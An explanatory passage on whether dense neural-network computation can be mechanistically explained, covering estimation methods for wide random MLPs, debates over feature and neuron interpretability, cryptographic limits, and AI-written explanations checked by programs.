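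Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and the center expects that, if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even if true, it guarantees less than many people want from an explanation. The hint must exist, but it may be hard to find, and a checker might accept hints that don't describe structure in any natural sense. The underlying principle also covers only surprising facts. It implies that there is a reason for a model's overall accuracy, but the model's preference for "big" over "large" in one sentence might be an accident of the random seed.

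### Predicting a network that has no features

A related objection is that the only way to find out what some systems do is to run them. A wide network with random weights looks like such a system, because it has no learned features and, if its inputs are Gaussian, its activations are dense at every layer.

Yet one can predict the average output of such a network without running it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) does this by tracking how the distribution of the activations changes from layer to layer. The method starts with the known mean and covariance of the inputs, uses simple algebra to calculate how each weight matrix changes them, and approximates the effect of the ReLU with a further formula. In the first layer, for example, a typical neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, so its average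 output after the ReLU is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$. For more accuracy, the method also tracks higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

The usual alternative is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the new method is faster by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new method outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation sampling did.

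The method is also good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Sampling $N$ random inputs is nearly useless for an event whose probability is far below $1/N$. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ with an error below 30%.

This is the clearest evidence that a dense computation can be predictable without being divisible into features. It is not a full explanation by the standard set out earlier, because it uses every weight and so is no shorter than the network. It also predicts only averages and probabilities, not what the network does with a particular input. Random weights are the easy case, since the approximations work best when nothing is systematically aligned. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction,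 with trained networks as the much harder inductive step.

### Do critics of features rule out mechanisms?

Some of the best-known scepticism about features targets what researchers have called the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that everything a network computes consists of directions acting on one another, and that each direction has a meaning a person could state. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

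Labeling the items a network stores may not be enough to explain its computation. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched thousands of positions. It stores the preference, but no single stored item is the reason for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that knowledge can be tacit in this way, present in how a system behaves without any symbol that stands for it. If all knowledge needed symbols, knowing how to use those symbols would need more symbols, and so on without end. Some variables also make sense only within a procedure. For example, a counter of how often a step has run has no particular connection to the text, so examples of text that activate it would give a researcher little help in labeling it.

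These are strong arguments against relying on a catalogue of features, but they don't rule out mechanistic explanation. "It searches these positions, scores each one like this and picks the best" is a mechanistic explanation, even though it is not a list of features. If anything, the critics make explaining dense computation look less hopeless, because they direct attention to what a process does instead of what a state contains.

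An explanation doesn't have to be local, any more than an account of a memory has to name a single brain cell. This is a reply to a different objection, that studying weights and activations is a waste of effort because training scatters the traces of anything in the world across the whole network, and nothing makes them collect in one place. There is also some pressure toward concentration, because if many later steps depend on whether a text is about a king, working that out once takes less computation than repeating it for each step. The objection has more force against explanations of a single pass through the network, since a language model takes its own output as new input and part of its computation therefore runs through the text.

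Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, blaming a flawed foundational assumption for what they regard as years of failure. They note that Google DeepMind had just made SAEs a lower priority. Earlier sections give plenty of support for their pessimism about SAEs. The track record is fair evidence about the methods, but it doesn't establish whether the project is impossible or just unfinished. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by more than two dozen researchers from companies and universities, treats the field's gaps as unfinished work. This is a modest defense, because an open problem may have no solution.

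*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) offers a much bolder defense, arguing that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and that most individual neurons make sense on their own. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. If so, the MLPs have readable units even where the residual stream is dense. Newsroom America (2026) cites two critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

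Both estimates could be roughly right, because understanding the parts is much easier than understanding what they do together. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold, from about 14,000 per token to about 290,000, based on the models' published dimensions.

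### Impossible, too long or not yet found

None of these arguments shows that dense computation has no explanation. The strongest argument for a limit in principle comes from cryptography and applies to sparse networks too. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. The Alignment Research Center accepts that weights scrambled this way would defeat analysis. The original program would still be a short explanation, but no one could find it. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, but nobody has proved that it never has a similar effect. The center plans to record structure as training creates it, so that nobody has to recover it afterwards.

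For language models, "not yet found" is the most accurate description of mechanistic explanations for non-sparse computation. Even the Alignment Research Center, which is among the optimists, admits in *A Mike's-Eye View* that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and feed it into an estimate, and that continued failure would be a bad sign.

Whether an explanation is too long depends on the reader. If each of the 290,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token had a ten-word description, the explanation of that token would be 2.9 million words long. No person would read it, even if it were accurate. An AI system could, and AI agents already write the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues evaluate. The limit on length is partly due to human patience, so using AI systems to read explanations can relax it.

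The Alignment Research Center, for example, recently gave a research direction a lower priority because of a proof that its researchers only partly understood. They had spent about a person-year on the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than random sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers checked in the proof language Lean. They understand it well enough to be sure that the obstacle is real and that it doesn't refute their weaker principle, that such an estimate can always at least match sampling. But they haven't worked it into a proper presentation, and the summary they published is AI-generated.

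People could treat an explanation of a network the same way. An AI system could write it, a program could check it, and researchers could use it to make predictions without reading all of it. This suits the center's researchers, who want explanations for tasks such as estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure and don't require the explanations to be understandable to people.

The counterexample was easy to check because the conjecture was precise. "This model doesn't deceive its users" has no agreed formal statement, and even the word "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to use strictly beating sampling as a formal substitute that AI systems could search for on their own, but the counterexample largely ended that hope. Predictions are easier to check, because researchers can change the network in ways the explanation's author has never seen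 and count how often the explanation gives the right result. Unlike a proof, which covers every case in its statement, a good score supports the explanation only for changes like the ones they tried.
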